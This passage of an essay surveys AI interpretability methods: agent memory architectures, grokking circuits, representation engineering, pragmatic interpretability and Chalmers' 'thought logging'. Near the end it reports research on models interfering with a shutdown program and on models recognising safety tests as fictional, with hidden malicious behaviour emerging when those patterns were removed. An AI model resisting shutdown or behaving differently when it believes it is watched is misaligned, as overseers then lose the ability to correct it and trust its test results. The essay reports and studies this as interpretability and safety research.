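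### Agents whose designers wrote the architecture

A language model can also be one part of a system whose memories and decision cycle engineers have designed. In *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), Theodore Sumers, Shunyu Yao and colleagues proposed a common way to describe such systems, drawing on Soar and other architectures. An agent has a working memory for its current situation and long-term memories for past events, facts and skills. In each cycle, it may retrieve memories and reason about them to propose and compare possible actions before carrying one out.

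In *Generative Agents* (2023), for example, Joon Sung Park and colleagues built a simulated town with 25 characters, each of which kept a list of its experiences in ordinary sentences. A program chose which experiences to give the language model by scoring each one for recency, importance and relevance to the present situation, and adding the scores. The recency score fell by 0.5% for every hour since the character had last used the memory, so after a day without use it was about 89% of its original value. This scoring does a similar job to activation in ACT-R, but uses a different formula.

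Commercial coding agents in 2026 use simpler versions of these ideas. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, reads project notes from text files at the start of a session and can summarise a long conversation to make room for more work. If it repeats a mistake, an engineer can correct the notes and run the task again.

In these systems, "memory" and "retrieval" describe parts that someone built, so the high-level description is as well founded as the description of the till's program. It also explains a good deal. For example, an agent that never retrieved a warning couldn't act on it, whatever its weights. But the labels can mislead, because a step called "planning" may produce a plan that doesn't affect what the model does. The only way to find out is to change the plan and see whether the action changes.

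The language model inside the agent remains as hard to explain as before. Ku and colleagues mention a proposal by Newell and Anderson to divide Marr's algorithmic level into algorithms and the architecture that runs them. This division is useful for a language agent because the designers can say exactly how memories reach the model, but the model learned the procedure that turns those memories into a decision.

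### Working from the bottom up

The four cases bear on a dispute about where researchers should begin. Bottom-up researchers try to identify features and circuits first and hope to combine them into explanations of larger behaviour. Their best argument is that they may find things nobody thought to look for, such as Claude's two paths for addition.

Their most complete result comes from a much smaller network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda and colleagues studied a network that learned addition on a "clock" with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 gives 7. The network at first memorised its training examples and failed on new ones. After much more training it suddenly began to answer nearly all of them correctly, a change that researchers call grokking. By then it represented each number as an angle and used the rule

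cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb) = cos(w(a + b)),

where a and b are the numbers and w sets how far each step goes around a circle. The researchers found the calculation in the weights and showed that it had been developing gradually before the sudden improvement.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that networks usually become simpler inside when this happens, as if a compact procedure had replaced a long list of examples. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to find readable algorithms, but the paper also calls the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning it has many interesting results and little agreement on basic concepts.

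Extending such success to large models has been harder. In 2023, Tom Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind examined how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, answered multiple-choice questions. They identified components that picked out the letter of the right answer, and partly explained them as tracking an item's position in a list. When they replaced the usual A, B, C and D with random letters, this explanation covered only part of what the components did.

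### Working from the top down

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that researchers should start from a high level of description. They compared AI models with other complex systems, such as the weather, which meteorologists don't explain by tracking individual molecules. They also doubted that anyone could reduce a terabyte-sized model to an explanation short enough to understand. This resembles Lillicrap and Kording's argument, but Hendrycks and Hiscott concluded that researchers should study the high-level patterns in a trained model instead of its training recipe.

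Their preferred method is representation engineering, which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. To study honesty, for example, researchers prompt a model to be honest in some cases and dishonest in others, then look for a direction in the activations that separates the two. They can use this direction to monitor the model, or add it to the activations to change its behaviour. Zou and colleagues used such directions to detect lies and make answers more truthful.

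This approach doesn't need a complete circuit, and it suits qualities that many components produce together. Its weakness is that the researcher has to choose the concept in advance. Prompts about honesty might also differ in tone or confidence, so the direction might capture those instead. The approach is also unlikely to reveal an unfamiliar method of addition, because nobody would have written prompts for it.

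The workspace study falls between the two sides. Gurnee and colleagues started with a property of human minds, the ability to put a thought into words, then used the model's detailed responses to find the matching patterns. Nanda describes the J-lens as a way to find the variables in a computation, not the algorithm that connects them. For example, it can show "spider" and then "8", but not how the model gets from one to the other.

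### Choosing methods by what they achieve

Nanda's own team changed direction in 2025. In March, it reported that sparse autoencoders had done worse than simple probes at detecting unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests, and it gave work on autoencoders lower priority. In December, it set aside the goal of fully reverse-engineering models in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team would instead start from a problem that matters for safety, try the simplest methods first and judge them by measurable success on that problem.

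One of its investigations used a simple method to explain why some models had interfered with a program that was about to shut them down. Another group had found this behavior, which looked like a wish to survive. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Nanda read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written and noticed that the model was prioritizing finishing its assigned tasks. When they changed the instructions to say clearly that shutdown came first, the interference stopped. Self-preservation and conflicting instructions are both high-level explanations, and in this case changing the wording was enough to choose between them.

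Judging methods by results protects researchers from explanations that merely sound convincing. But a tool that works for reasons nobody understands may fail when conditions change.

Researchers have already used the J-lens in safety tests, where it sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" when a model appeared to recognise that the situation was artificial. Gurnee and colleagues report that removing the patterns corresponding to those words could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. Nanda expects the tool to be useful for suggesting hypotheses in such investigations, but also to miss important things and raise false alarms.

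### Reading out beliefs and goals

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers thinks researchers should explain AI systems through propositional attitudes, not just a list of concepts. These are attitudes, such as belief or desire, toward a proposition, which is something that can be true or false. Believing that it is raining and wanting the rain to stop are examples. His long-term goal is a running record of a system's beliefs, goals and probabilities, which he calls thought logging. To avoid arguments about consciousness, he allows that an AI system may have only states that work like beliefs and desires.

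His best argument is that people normally explain and predict actions in this way. Knowing that a model has a feature for "bomb" active is much less useful than knowing whether it believes the user is building one, fears that the user is, or is writing a film script. The J-lens has this limitation. A list that contains "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related, and Gurnee and colleagues describe it as a flat collection of concepts.

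Some of the most promising evidence comes from models that play board games. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model only on lists of Othello moves and found that they could read the state of each square from the model's activations. When they changed the activations to represent a different board, the model predicted moves that were legal on the new board. Researchers can therefore attribute something like "this square is black" to the model and test the claim by changing its activations. However, Othello has 64 squares and fixed rules, so researchers knew every proposition to look for.

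Ordinary beliefs are harder. Keller and Eisenmann discuss a test in which a character finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn. Older models such as GPT-3.5 could often say that the character would expect chocolate. When Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 often still answered "chocolate". He concluded that it probably did not understand other people's beliefs. Later researchers found that many such errors disappeared when they stated that anyone can see what is inside a transparent bag. The model may have been able to keep track of the character's beliefs but failed to work out what she could see. A thought log would be valuable if researchers could use it to distinguish those two failures.
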